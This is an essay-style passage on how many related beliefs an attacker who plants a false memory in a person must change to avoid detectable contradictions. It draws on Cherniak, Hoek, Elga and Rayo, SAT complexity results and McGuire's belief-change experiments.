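The full brother produces seven conflicts, but the surgeon can remove them all by deleting six beliefs (1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 10), because belief 6 is part of two conflicts. Fewer than six changes would not be enough, since no two of the conflicts 1, 2, 3, 4 with 5, 6 with 7, and 10 share a belief, and each therefore needs a separate change.

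This repair is consistent, but it leaves Tom in a very strange state. He is sure that he grew up with a brother, remembers nothing about him, and has no belief left that would make this surprising. He is much like Dennett's Tom in the bar. Belief 6 also probably wouldn't stay deleted, because everything else Tom knows about memory and families would lead him back to it. A sensible surgeon would be very reluctant to delete belief 6 and would delete 7 and 9 instead, which brings the number of changes to seven.

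If the surgeon only deletes belief 7, Tom will search his memory the next time somebody asks, find no brother there, and form the belief again, so the surgeon has to give him memories of a brother. One might be enough to make belief 7 false, but a man who grew up with his brother should have thousands. Each added memory has a place, a date and other people in it, and any of these can create a new conflict. This seems to be why Dennett's most successful surgeon had to insert so much.

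The half-brother requires changing only beliefs 1, 4, 8 and 10. Four changes is again the minimum, because the four conflicts have no belief in common. Tom can keep his mother's story, the three-person house and the truthful answer to the doctor. He needs no childhood memories of a half-brother he heard about only last year, and his ignorance is to be expected. The surgeon should probably add a memory of the conversation in which Tom got the news, but that is much less to add than a childhood of memories.

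So an attacker may avoid more changes by choosing the planted belief well than by repairing around it cleverly. If the surgeon only wants Tom to believe he has an older brother in Cleveland, and a half-brother will do, planting a half-brother takes a little over half as many changes, even before counting the memories.

### What a cover story can and can't save

A cover story is an added belief, and in ordinary logic adding a belief never removes a contradiction. If ten statements can't all be true, adding an eleventh doesn't change that. A cover story can therefore reduce how much an attacker must change in only two ways. It can make it plausible to give up or weaken a belief involved in several contradictions, or it can explain facts that are consistent with the planted belief but make it hard to accept.

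With the full brother, the obvious belief to change is belief 6. The surgeon could weaken it to "nobody forgets a brother they grew up with, unless illness destroys the memories", and add "a fever when I was fifteen destroyed my memories of my brother". Beliefs 7 and 9 can now stay. The surgeon still makes seven changes (five deletions, one weakening and one addition), but none of them involves inventing a childhood, so the repair takes much less work.

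The fever raises new questions for Tom. Why did it destroy his memories of a brother but not of the family dog? Which hospital treated him? And if his brother was alive all along, why did nobody mention him in the years between the fever and the day Tom told a doctor he knew of no siblings? The last question is the worst because it arises from belief 9, which the cover story was supposed to save. The surgeon may have to delete belief 9 after all, or add a belief about a family quarrel to explain the silence.

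In the half-brother example, suppose that Tom's mother has never mentioned a stepson, that no stranger came to his grandmother's funeral, and that his father's photograph albums show only one boy. None of these facts contradicts the planted belief, but without a cover story each would need its own explanation or false memory. The cover story explains all three by adding one belief, that Tom's father was ashamed of having left his first son and hid him from everybody until last year. It also gives Tom a reason to think that belief 8 was mistaken, whereas simply deleting belief 8 would have left a gap.

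Tom might still wonder why his father chose last year to tell him, whether his mother knows, and why he himself hasn't telephoned his half-brother since. These questions have ordinary answers, and a person in that situation might be unsure of some of them. Shame is therefore a better cover story than a fever. An attacker can add a belief with few further changes when an honest believer could leave open the questions it raises.

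### How hard it is to find the conflicts

A patient reader can find the conflicts among ten beliefs by eye, but finding them in a whole mind requires a search. The crudest way to test a set of statements for consistency is to write out a truth table, which lists every combination of true and false for the basic statements involved, and check whether any combination makes the whole set true. Ten basic statements give 1,024 combinations. Each additional basic statement doubles the number, so $n$ of them give $2^n$.

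In *Minimal Rationality*, Cherniak (1986) imagined a computer that checks each line of a truth table in the time light takes to cross a proton. Even after twenty billion years, then an estimate of the age of the universe, it could not finish the table for a system of only 138 logically independent beliefs.

The arithmetic is about right. Light crosses a proton in roughly $5.6 \times 10^{-24}$ seconds, so the machine would get through about $10^{41}$ lines, and the table for 138 statements has $2^{138}$, or about $3.5 \times 10^{41}$. With the current estimate of the universe's age, 13.8 billion years, 136 beliefs would be too many to check, and Tom must have far more.

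But Cherniak's number assumes brute force, which isn't necessary. The usual test problem, 3-SAT, is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of conditions. Each condition gives a truth value for up to three statements and is met if at least one of them has the value given. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, mentions a 1985 algorithm that solves 3-SAT in a number of steps that grows as $\varphi^n$, where $n$ is the number of statements and $\varphi$ is the golden ratio, about 1.618. For 138 statements that is about $7 \times 10^{28}$ steps, apart from a factor for the length of the list, and Cherniak's machine would need less than a week to do them.

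An algorithm from 2018 reduces the base to about 1.328. The same 138 statements then take around $10^{17}$ steps, which the machine would finish in under a millionth of a second. An ordinary computer doing a billion steps a second would need about three years. These comparisons assume that one can write the beliefs as a 3-SAT problem without adding many new statements, which isn't always possible. Still, they show that we can learn little about consistency checking in general from the number 138. Programs in everyday industrial use often solve much larger instances quickly, although they fail on some.

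In the worst case, each of these algorithms still takes about cⁿ steps, where c is greater than 1 but less than 2, so none of them could handle a large enough mind. Computer scientists call 3-SAT *NP-complete*. NP is the class of problems whose solutions one can check quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Every other problem in NP reduces to an NP-complete problem, so a fast algorithm for 3-SAT would give a fast algorithm for all of them.

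Finding the *smallest* repair is at least as hard. Massoli notes that the statisticians' version, choosing the smallest set of survey answers to change, is NP-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP.

Predicting what the victim will believe afterwards appears to be harder still. In *On the Complexity of Propositional Knowledge Base Revision, Updates, and Counterfactuals* (1992), Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob asked how hard it is to decide whether a statement q follows from a finite base T after T is revised by a new statement p. They examined many proposed revision methods, and for most of them the problem is complete for a class called $\Pi_2^p$, one level above NP and coNP.

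Intuitively, the extra level comes from having to do one search inside another. Tom will believe q after the revision exactly when q holds on *every* best way of fitting p into his beliefs, and confirming that a particular way is among the best requires ruling out all better ones. Some revision methods are easier, and when p is short, as a planted sentence usually is, several drop to a lower complexity class that is still intractable as far as anyone knows.

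Eiter and Gottlob also use only simple statements joined by words like "and", "or" and "not". Real beliefs include "every" and "some", as belief 6 does. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide every case in the full logic of those words.

This difficulty does not necessarily protect Tom, because worst cases may be rare in real minds and the difficulty lies mostly in finding the smallest repair. A surgeon willing to make more changes than necessary can write a complete and coherent story in which Tom has the brother, go through his stored beliefs once, and change each one that is false in the story. All the stored beliefs are then true in a single situation, so they are consistent, by the argument about closure above. Ten thousand stored beliefs would take ten thousand comparisons. The surgeon must know what Tom has stored and have a story detailed enough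 to settle each item. These demands are large, but they don't grow exponentially. This method would also remove contradictions that Tom had before the operation and that had nothing to do with a brother, so it could leave his beliefs suspiciously consistent.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis fails

Until October 2026, most discussions of this subject could add that checking consistency almost certainly takes exponential time. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* in 1999. They conjectured that there is some constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case. Under this hypothesis, better algorithms might lower c, but never to zero.

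The hypothesis is false. OpenAI and Anthropic each published a refutation in the last week of October, both found by AI models. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) credits the core algorithm to an internal Claude model, which found it on October 16 with no human input, and the result has a computer-checked proof. In the blog post Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm. Apart from a factor that grows only as a power of the problem's size, it is

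$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}.$$

The exponent still grows with n, but more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. So for any constant $c > 0$, the new algorithms take fewer steps than an algorithm that takes $2^{cn}$ steps, once the mind is large enough.

"Large enough" here means larger than anything physical. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated the size at which the proved bound for Anthropic's algorithm begins to beat the best older methods. For general 3-SAT, the original version needs about $2^{2.2 \times 10^{12}}$ variables, and Majdoddin's improvements lower the estimate to about $2^{8.6 \times 10^{9}}$. A human brain has perhaps $10^{15}$ connections between neurons, or about $2^{50}$, so even a mind that stored a separate belief in every connection would be far too small. Impagliazzo, in the interview in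 The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), expects no immediate consequences for almost all people.

Even in theory, most of the difficulty remains after the refutation. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes going back to a weaker conjecture from 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis. In one equivalent form, it states that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ steps, for any constant ε > 0. The new algorithms are consistent with this conjecture, and the paper proves that many hardness results that relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis still hold under it with a slightly smaller exponent. The new method also doesn't automatically speed up other problems in NP. As Computational Complexity explains, translating a problem such as the travelling salesman into 3-SAT can add so many variables that the gain disappears. The same could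 happen when translating the search for a smallest repair.

It is still unknown whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* says that many regard the conjecture that P and NP differ as the most fundamental in the field. In 2026 Claude proved Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic counterpart, but NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* points out that this is a separate problem. If P did equal NP, smallest repairs and the answers to Eiter and Gottlob's revision problems would, in principle, be quick to find.

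### The same search for attacker and victim

None of this favours the attacker over the victim, because a surgeon checking the finished work and a Tom who suspects that something is wrong with his beliefs must both work out whether the same set of statements is consistent. Any algorithm that speeds up this check would help both of them, if both can run it. In practice the surgeon may have an advantage, such as a computer and a list of Tom's stored beliefs, while Tom has only what comes to mind.

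The surgeon has to rule out every conflict, whereas Tom needs to find only one. How hard the search is depends a lot on how many beliefs a conflict involves. If Tom has ten thousand stored beliefs and two of them contradict each other, there are about 50 million pairs to check. A computer would finish almost at once, but Tom, checking one pair a second without sleep, would take about a year and a half. If the conflict involves three beliefs, there are about 167 billion groups, and he would need more than five thousand years.

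Once Tom has the right three beliefs in front of him, he can quickly confirm that they conflict. He believes that he has a brother in Cleveland, that Cleveland is in Ohio, and that he has no relatives in Ohio. He doesn't have to examine his other 9,997 beliefs, because no further belief could make these three true together. Confirming a conflict that runs through hundreds of beliefs could be as hard as the original search. But if somebody had worked out the contradiction and written down the steps, Tom could check them one at a time.

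## How far a finite mind follows the consequences of a belief

Tom can't list his beliefs, so he can't search them pair by pair. He can compare only those that come to mind together. In *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, Cherniak (1983) argued that philosophers had ignored this limit, and he used Quine's web of belief as one of his main examples. Cherniak read Quine as predicting how people actually revise their beliefs, since Quine elsewhere described the links between sentences as conditioned responses. Cherniak thought this prediction was often false.

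### A small working memory and a large store

Cherniak took his alternative from the psychology of his time. A person's short-term or working memory contains what she is thinking about now. It has room for about six items, such as randomly chosen words, and loses them within half a minute unless she repeats them. Her long-term memory has no practical limit and contains nearly everything she believes, but she can't reason from those beliefs, compare them or act on them until she recalls them into working memory. Two contradictory beliefs can therefore stay in long-term memory for a lifetime if she never recalls both at once.

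In one of Cherniak's examples, a man called Smith wants to know whether a petrol tank is empty, so he lights a match and looks in. Smith knows that a flame can ignite petrol. He also knows that the match has a flame, since he wouldn't touch the tip, and he doesn't want to die. According to Cherniak, Smith stores the two beliefs separately, one under ways of igniting things and the other under ways of lighting things up. He needs light, so he searches only the second category.

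Experts also fail to connect things they know. At least ten years before Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, many microbiologists knew that moulds cause clear spots in bacterial cultures, and that bacteria are not growing in those spots. Yet they did not consider that moulds might release something that stops bacteria. Cherniak suggests that they stored the two facts separately, the first with laboratory lore about contamination and the second with microbiological theory.

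Cherniak says that such lapses follow predictable patterns, but in both examples he infers how the beliefs were filed in memory from the lapse itself. The microbiologists might instead have thought of the possibility and found it uninteresting. His argument requires only the weaker claim that people can hold two beliefs and fail to combine them.

Cherniak argues against the reply that Smith, at the fatal moment, didn't believe the match had a flame. Smith would then have to lose and regain the belief every time he acted against it and then in line with it. If that reply were right, Carla's belief about the year of the move might lapse whenever she talked about the mall, and the attacker would have nothing to repair.

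### Why memory needs compartments

Cherniak argues that any mind with a small working memory and a large store of beliefs needs this filing. Only recalled beliefs can guide action, so a person acts sensibly only if she often recalls the relevant ones in time. If her recall were random, her actions would have so little to do with her supposed beliefs that we could not say she had any.

An exhaustive search would find the relevant beliefs, but too late. At one belief per second, Tom would need nearly three hours to go through ten thousand beliefs before deciding whether to light a match. He therefore has to limit his search to part of his memory, which works better than chance only if beliefs that are likely to bear on each other are stored together. Because he doesn't search the rest, he will tend to miss inferences and contradictions between beliefs in different parts.

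In Cherniak's account, two beliefs are in different compartments to the extent that a person tends not to recall them together. Compartments that are too large take too long to search, and if they are too small, she will often search the wrong one. Too many small, sharply separated compartments would break her beliefs into unrelated fragments, while a few large ones might make her seem to be several people.

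The best way to file beliefs also depends on the questions a person is likely to ask. If two beliefs together entail a third that doesn't interest her, that entailment gives her no reason to store them together. Contradictory beliefs are an exception, according to Cherniak, because a contradiction makes beliefs relevant to each other whatever the person wants. But she can't file them together for this reason until she has noticed the contradiction.

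Carla probably associates the mall story with other childhood mishaps, and the year of the move with old addresses and schools. An attacker who left the year unchanged would be relying on those topics rarely coming up together. That is risky because Carla, like everyone else, sometimes connects memories she usually keeps separate.

### Minimal rationality and the cost of inferences

Cherniak's minimal rationality allows these lapses, but not unlimited ones. If a person drew no useful inferences and removed no inconsistencies, we would have no grounds for saying she had beliefs. The standard is stricter for whatever is in working memory. Suppose Jones has proved a = b at one stage of a long derivation and b = c at another. He may later wonder whether a = c, and we wouldn't doubt that he believes both equations. If he had both in mind and still couldn't see that a = c, we would suspect that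 he hadn't understood them.

Hoek (2024), in *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions*, builds on Cherniak's idea that people are less likely to make an inference the more time and effort it takes. Getting from the axioms of arithmetic to Fermat's last theorem was extremely hard. Solving a simple Sudoku is much easier, and it is easier still to conclude that Socrates is mortal from the belief that everyone is.

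This suggests a simple rule, that a rational person believes whatever follows from her beliefs by an easy step. But the rule demands far too much, because a long proof can consist entirely of easy steps. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, prove a version of this for degrees of confidence. Let q(A) be a person's confidence in A. If A obviously entails B, she shouldn't be more confident in A than in B. Now take a chain of statements A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ in which each obviously entails the next. She must then have

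q(A₁) ≤ q(A₂) ≤ … ≤ q(Aₙ),

and so q(A₁) ≤ q(Aₙ), even if it would take her years to find the steps in between. If people obeyed the rule, an attacker could not leave a contradiction alone merely because it was many easy steps away.

Considering how much effort each step of reasoning takes avoids this problem. A thousand easy steps can add up to more effort than anyone will make, but effortless steps never add up to any effort. Hoek therefore proposes that a rational person automatically believes only what follows by effortless steps. For example, someone who believes that John is nasty, brutish and short already believes that John is short. Repeating steps of this kind can't lead her to anything surprising, because a part of a part of her belief is itself a part of her belief.

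To keep some inferences effortless and others not, Hoek needs a finer way of telling beliefs apart than by the possible situations in which they are true. Many philosophers have thought that the content of a belief is just the set of those situations. If they are right, and A entails B, then believing "A" is the same as believing "A and B", because the two are true in exactly the same situations. A person who believes A could then reach B without effort by dropping half of "A and B". Everything that follows from a single belief would take no effort to infer, however hard it is to prove.

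### Beliefs as answers to questions

Hoek proposes that beliefs are answers to particular questions. The belief that Paul is going to Paris next week is different if it answers "When is Paul going to Paris?" than if it answers "Where is Paul going next week?" A question divides the possibilities into alternatives, and a person can't believe an answer until she can tell the alternatives apart.

One question is *part* of another if every complete answer to the second also answers the first. "What month is it?" is part of "What is the date?", so someone who believes that it is 13 March also believes that it is March. We can write a belief as a pair (Q, A) of a question and an answer to it. Then (Q, A) contains (R, B) exactly when R is part of Q and A entails B, and a rational person believes everything that her beliefs contain. "The wall is blue" entails "either the wall is blue or something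 is wrong with the lights", but she can believe the first without believing the second, because she may never have asked about the lights.

Beliefs about overlapping questions must agree where the questions overlap. For example, a person's beliefs about the ages of Alice and Bob must agree with their beliefs about the ages of Bob and Carmen on how old Bob is. A change in belief can therefore spread through a chain of overlapping questions to a topic that has nothing in common with the first. Hoek calls this structure a web of questions. As in Quine's picture, beliefs are connected, but by themes rather than entailments.

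In this theory, an inconsistency is *blatant* when beliefs give different answers to a question they share, and *opaque* otherwise. A minimally rational person avoids blatant inconsistencies but may have any number of opaque ones. In Hoek's example, Joe believes that he has to go to Sarah's party, that the party is on Wednesday, and that he has Wednesday free. These beliefs answer separate questions, so he may not notice the inconsistency until he combines the date with each of the other two.

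The distinction explains why Dennett's surgeon fails so quickly with Tom while Carla's story may last. Tom's planted belief that he has a sibling blatantly contradicts his belief that he is an only child, so the attacker has to repair the inconsistency. Carla's beliefs about where she got lost and when her family first came to the city are about different things, so she can hold both until something makes her consider them together.

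An opaque inconsistency can go unnoticed even when its parts overlap. Suppose someone believes that Hob is taller than Nob, Nob is taller than Cob, and Cob is taller than Hob. Any two of these beliefs have one man in common and can be true together, but all three cannot. A planted story could have the same structure, so that three friends who each heard a different part would find nothing wrong.

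Hoek relies mostly on everyday examples to support the claim that ordinary people avoid blatant inconsistencies. It is also hard to know which question a belief answers for a given person, so an attacker would have to guess.

### Three obstacles, and the repairs they save

If people often reason by taking up new questions, they will miss consequences of their beliefs when they don't take up the right questions. Hoek proves that a minimally rational agent with views on every question would be ideally rational, with consistent beliefs that include all their consequences. An attacker who left any contradiction in such a mind would fail at once. In anyone else, some contradictions can remain because the victim can't frame the question that would expose them, finds it too large to handle, or doesn't think to ask it.

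People can't frame a question if they lack the concepts for it. In an example Hoek takes from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, King William believed that he could avoid war with France, but he did not believe that he could avoid nuclear war with France, because he had no idea what that was. Even someone who could describe all the alternatives may need a concept to see how to divide them up. The mathematician Leonhard Euler treated the city of Königsberg as a graph, a set of points joined by lines, and showed that no round trip could cross each of the city's seven bridges exactly once. A round trip leaves each piece of land as often as it arrives there, so each piece needs an even number of bridges, but all four pieces in Königsberg had an odd number.

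If an attacker planted in a resident of Königsberg, before Euler, a memory of having made that walk, the memory would contradict her knowledge of where the bridges are. She would find it hard to see the contradiction, so the attacker could leave that knowledge alone. This difficulty spares the attacker few repairs in Carla's case, since any adult can ask what year her family moved. It also disappears once somebody teaches the victim the missing concept.

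A conflict is harder to notice when the victim must combine many beliefs to find it. Hoek describes learning a new city as separate routes, from the hotel to the square, from the square to the museum, and from the museum to a restaurant. He can't work out a short way back, but a friend with the same information sees that they have walked in a circle and that the hotel is a few blocks away. If an attacker planted the belief that even the shortest way back takes an hour, only the friend would be likely to notice the conflict. Training also makes a difference. London taxi drivers spend three to four years learning the city, and studies that Hoek cites found that part of the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, grew in successful trainees. So the same planted belief might need more repairs in a taxi driver than in a tourist.

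Finally, a question may be easy to understand and small enough to answer, but never occur to the victim. Suppose Jack is looking at Kate, and Kate is looking at George. Jack is unmarried and George is married. Is an unmarried person looking at a married one? The answer is yes. If Kate is married, Jack is an unmarried person looking at her, and if she isn't, she is an unmarried person looking at George. But Hoek reports a survey by the psychologists Toplak and Stanovich in which 86% of people answered that there was not enough information to tell. People only have to ask whether Kate is married and consider both possibilities, but they may see no point in asking because they haven't been told the answer.

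These people missed the consequence even though they had all the facts in front of them and were trying to answer the question. But they said only that the answer was uncertain, and they might still have resisted a planted belief that the answer was no. A single hint also makes the answer obvious.

This last obstacle probably saves the attacker the most repairs in Carla's case. She knows the year of the move and could easily compare it with her age in the story, but nothing about getting lost in a mall prompts her to.

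### Fragmented minds and limited awareness

Hoek's web competes with models in which a mind is divided into *fragments*, several bodies of belief that guide a person in different circumstances. Each fragment is coherent, but fragments may disagree. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, credit the idea to Stalnaker and to the philosopher David Lewis's *Logic for Equivocators*. Their own version is a table that lists the situations a person may face and the information she can access in each. Jack, for example, can immediately say which apartment Beatrice Ogden lives in, but he can't name the person in apartment 23-H.

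The table can also describe outright conflict between the information a person uses for different tasks. Elga and Rayo imagine a witness who confidently picks men with thin, bearded faces out of line-ups, but helps a police artist draw a fat, beardless face. We have to specify which information she uses for which task, because a witness who did the opposite would be equally confused about the culprit's appearance.

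If minds are like this, an attacker could plant a belief that guides Carla when she tells stories about her childhood but not when she fills in forms. Hoek objects that the model allows too much, because a fragmented person could believe a statement in one fragment and its negation in another. Knowing what she believes would then no longer tell us what she doesn't believe. He suspects that minds divide this way mainly in pathological cases, such as split-brain patients. Elga and Rayo's witness is invented, but she doesn't seem pathological, and they also cite experiments that found fragmented representations in tasks about spatial layouts. Schwarz, another philosopher, finds fragmentation models promising but crude.

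The computer scientists Fagin and Halpern (1985) take a different approach in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*. In one of their logics, roughly speaking, a person must be aware of a concept before she can have beliefs about it. This works well for King William, but Hoek points out that it doesn't allow rational people to have inconsistent beliefs. It therefore can't describe Carla. Fagin and Halpern have a separate logic for such cases, in which an agent is a "society of minds" whose clusters of belief may contradict each other.

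How much an attacker has to repair depends on the model. In a fragmented mind, even a flat contradiction can last while the two beliefs stay in different fragments. In Hoek's web, the attacker has to remove every blatant inconsistency and can leave only the opaque ones.

### Defining the examined set

Elga and Rayo's situations make it possible to define the examined set more exactly. Let p be the planted belief and B everything the victim has stored once the attacker has finished. Let S be the situations she will face during the period that matters to the attacker. For each situation s in S, let A(s) be the statements that she, or someone questioning her, considers together in s. A statement q belongs to the examined set if it meets two conditions:

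- There is a set D of beliefs from B such that D and p are consistent and together entail q, but D alone does not.
- q belongs to A(s) for at least one s in S.

Consistency is required because, in standard logic, contradictory statements entail everything. Without this requirement, a single conflict left in B could make every statement a consequence of p. The requirement that D alone does not entail q excludes beliefs that have nothing to do with p.

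The planted belief survives the period unchallenged only if no A(s) contains a conflict that the victim or her questioner would recognise. The examined set as a whole need not be consistent. If Carla considers one consequence in March and another that contradicts it in June, she may never notice. But if someone writes down her answers and reads them back to her, they all belong to a single A(s).

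The number of inference steps between a planted belief and its consequences depends on what counts as a step, so this definition is hard to replace with a radius, such as having an attacker repair everything within three steps of the belief. Some fragmentation theorists treat deduction as putting separate beliefs together. Hoek points out that, on this view, any conclusion that needs all nine axioms of arithmetic takes eight joinings to reach, whether it is Fermat's last theorem or the fact that the order of multiplication makes no difference.

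Even a perfect measure of how hard each consequence is to derive would not show the attacker which ones people will ask about. Suppose Tom's hall clock is right, and an attacker makes him believe it is ten minutes fast. Every working morning, Tom combines this belief with the time on the clock, the length of his walk and the train timetable to decide whether he has time for another coffee. That takes several steps, and on the first morning he will probably miss his train. The planted belief also entails, in one step, that at least one clock in the street is fast, but nobody will ever ask him about that.

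Some consequences are even closer to the belief and just as safe. If Dickens is among the writers Carla distinguishes, then on Hoek's theory her belief about who wrote *Hamlet* already contains, without any further inference, the claim that either Shakespeare or Dickens did, which is of no practical use. The microbiologists, by contrast, were only a short inference away from an idea of great practical importance, and they missed it for at least a decade.

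### When the examined set grows

Relying on the examined set is a problem because the set grows. One reason it grows is that people think harder when more depends on the answer. Elga and Rayo treat deciding what to think about next as a choice with benefits and drawbacks, like any other. In their example, someone offers Sherlock Holmes's friend Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if a very complicated sentence is true. At first Watson thinks it might well be true. He then works through it piece by piece, finds that it is a contradiction and declines. If only a penny had been at stake, he might reasonably not have bothered to check. Carla might likewise never think about dates until she has to tell the mall story in court.

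More time has a similar effect. Dantas (2016), in *Almost Ideal*, considers what a finite reasoner would believe at the limit of its reasoning, given enough time and other resources. He argues that, for some relevant logics, such a reasoner can approach maximum rationality only at this limit. Tools also help. A map would show Hoek the short way back to his hotel, and dates written on paper could show Carla a conflict that she would never find in her head.

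Other people's questions may be the greatest danger to a planted belief. The logician Gottlob Frege invented a system for the foundations of mathematics and understood its axioms as well as anyone, but in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that it was inconsistent. On Elga and Rayo's account, Frege could access the crucial information only when he was presented with Russell's particular case. Hoek also cites evidence that people are better at recognising a good question than at thinking of one. So although Carla's failure to ask the relevant question saves the attacker more repairs than any other obstacle in her case, a stranger could prompt her to ask it with a single remark.

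This is a serious objection to any claim that an attacker can decide once, in advance, which repairs to skip. It doesn't show that the attacker needs full repair, because the examined set is finite in any finite period and grows mainly towards questions that somebody has a reason to ask. If Carla goes to court, the lawyers will ask about dates and addresses, but not about all of the infinitely many statements that her beliefs entail. The attacker can therefore leave many conflicts unrepaired for a limited time, unless the belief has to withstand every possible examination.

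How far the set grows also depends on what the victim believes. Carla will check her memories more carefully if she suspects something is wrong with them, but a person whose beliefs fit together well enough for daily life has little reason to look for contradictions.

If Carla does find an inconsistency, it need not lead her to the attacker. Cherniak discusses someone who adds "at least some of my beliefs are false" to her other beliefs. This guarantees that her beliefs are inconsistent, but he thinks she should accept the new belief, because it is very likely true and her beliefs were probably inconsistent already. So when Carla notices that the dates don't fit, a mistaken memory is a more ordinary explanation than tampering.

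## What people do when one of their beliefs is changed

Cherniak's account of memory and Hoek's web of questions predict that when one belief changes, people will revise some related beliefs and leave others alone. The psychologist William McGuire measured this in *Cognitive Consistency and Attitude Change* (1960) and related papers. He gave students a long list of statements and asked how likely each was to be true. Some of the statements formed logical arguments but were scattered through the list. One argument was that the city's health authority will outlaw any recreation that seriously endangers health, that pollution will make swimming at the local beaches a serious danger, and that the authority will therefore outlaw swimming there.

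In a later session, the students read messages that argued for one of the premises, for example that pollution was making the beaches dangerous. The messages never mentioned the conclusion. The students rated the statements again immediately afterwards and a week later.

People's belief in the conclusion shifted in the direction logic required, although nobody had argued for the conclusion itself. The shift was smaller than their new view of the premise implied. McGuire had expected this inertia, and he also expected the change to spread to the conclusion over time. The gap had narrowed by the last session, but this is only weak evidence that the change spread, because a message's effect on the premise also fades, which alone would narrow the gap.

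### How far a conclusion should move

Whether this spread was weak depends on how much of it to expect. Wyer and Albarracin (2005), in *Belief formation, organization, and change*, give a formula that Wyer developed from McGuire's. If A is the premise and C the conclusion, then a consistent person's degrees of belief satisfy

P(C) = P(A) × P(C|A) + P(¬A) × P(C|¬A),

where P(C|A) is how likely she thinks C is if A is true. The second half covers other reasons for C, such as the authority closing the beaches because of sharks. If a message changes only her belief in A, her belief in C should change by

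ΔP(C) = ΔP(A) × (P(C|A) − P(C|¬A)).

Suppose someone thinks a ban has a 0.8 chance if the water is dangerous and a 0.2 chance if it isn't. A message that raises their belief in the danger from 0.3 to 0.7 should then raise their belief in a ban from 0.38 to 0.62, a rise of 0.24 compared with 0.4 for the premise. Ignoring the other reasons for a ban would give a predicted rise of 0.32, so some apparent inertia may come from leaving those reasons out of the calculation.

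Wyer, in *Quantitative prediction of belief and opinion change*, tested the formula on 49 undergraduates. They read descriptions of nine hypothetical situations, each in two parts, so he could see whether a change in their belief about one event changed their belief about a second by the amount the formula predicted. According to Wyer and Albarracin, the formula usually came within 0.05 of people's answers across several studies of this type, without being tuned to fit the data. But Wyer's students had just read how the two events were related, while Carla has never read how getting lost in the mall relates to the year her family moved.

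The mall story entails that she was in the city at five, so P(C|A) is 1. If she is certain of the story, she should be equally certain that she was in the city then.

When one belief changes, reminders affect which others change with it. Yi (1990) found in *The indirect effects of advertisements designed to change product attribute beliefs* that an advertisement aimed at one belief about a product also changed beliefs it never mentioned. The effect depended on how people had organised their beliefs beforehand and on cues in the advertisement. An attacker who plants a belief through a booklet or a conversation may therefore change other beliefs by accident, through what else the booklet or conversation mentions.

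### Conclusions that outlive their premises

In *Perseverance in Self-Perception and Social Perception* (1975), Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked students to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. Regardless of the students' answers, the experimenters told some that they had done very well and others that they had done badly. The experimenters then admitted that they had made up the scores, but students given high scores still rated their ability higher than students given low scores did.

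The invented score was a planted belief, and the students gave it up as soon as they heard the truth. But the conclusions they had drawn from it remained, much like Tom's saved total of four grandchildren.

Part of the reason may be that people find their own support for a conclusion while they still believe the premise. In *Perseverance of Social Theories*, Craig Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) had people read two case histories suggesting either that risk-takers make better firefighters or that they make worse ones. The experimenters later told them that the cases were fictitious, but many participants kept the theory, particularly if they had written an explanation of why it might be true. Someone who has worked out why cautious people make bad firefighters no longer needs the case histories to believe it. This could help an attacker, because a victim who discovers that a planted belief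 is false may keep acting on conclusions she drew from it.

### What a question does

McGuire also noticed that merely asking people about related beliefs made their answers more consistent the next time. He called this the *Socratic effect*. He proposed that when people state such beliefs within a few minutes of each other on a questionnaire, they notice any conflict between them and then change one or more of the beliefs to reduce it.

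Wyer and Albarracin report that Rosen and Wyer confirmed the effect in 1972, with two sessions a week apart. Henninger and Wyer's 1976 results make it less likely that the effect occurs only because people use a rating scale more steadily the second time. Consistency improved only among people who had rated their belief in the conclusion before their beliefs in the premises. Those who rated the premises first were already consistent in the first session and didn't improve. Practice with the scale should have helped both groups, although the premises-first group had less room for improvement.

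Henninger and Wyer suggested that people find it easier to adjust a conclusion to fit its premises than the reverse. People who already had the premises in mind could adjust the conclusion on the spot. Otherwise, the adjustment showed up only when they answered again.

If that is right, it matters to an attacker whether the planted belief is a premise or a conclusion. Suppose the surgeon plants in Tom only the belief that he has a relative in Ohio. When a friend asks him to list his relatives and where they live, the easy adjustment is to drop the planted belief. If the surgeon instead plants the belief that Tom's father had an earlier son, who lives in Cleveland, the same habit is likely to lead Tom to conclude that he does have a relative in Ohio, and the surgeon has one fewer repair to make.

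The Socratic effect may not be universal. Norenzayan and Kim (2000), whom Wyer and Albarracin cite, found it among Westerners but not Asians. The suggested reason is that Asians think less analytically and so feel less need to reason in syllogisms. An attacker would learn little about any particular victim from such broad groups.

Only some questions lead people to connect related beliefs. In an experiment by Wyer and Hartwick (1984), people read a jumbled list that included statements of causes and their effects. One stated that heavy trucks destroy road surfaces, for example, and another that the weight limit for trucks may come down. Some people then judged how likely the effect was, or how desirable the cause was. Several days later, remembering one of the two statements helped them remember the other. Judging how likely the cause was, or how desirable the effect was, created no such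 link. Wyer and Hartwick suggest that people look for causes when they judge whether something will happen and for consequences when they judge whether it would be good. They tend to stop at the first relevant thing they find.

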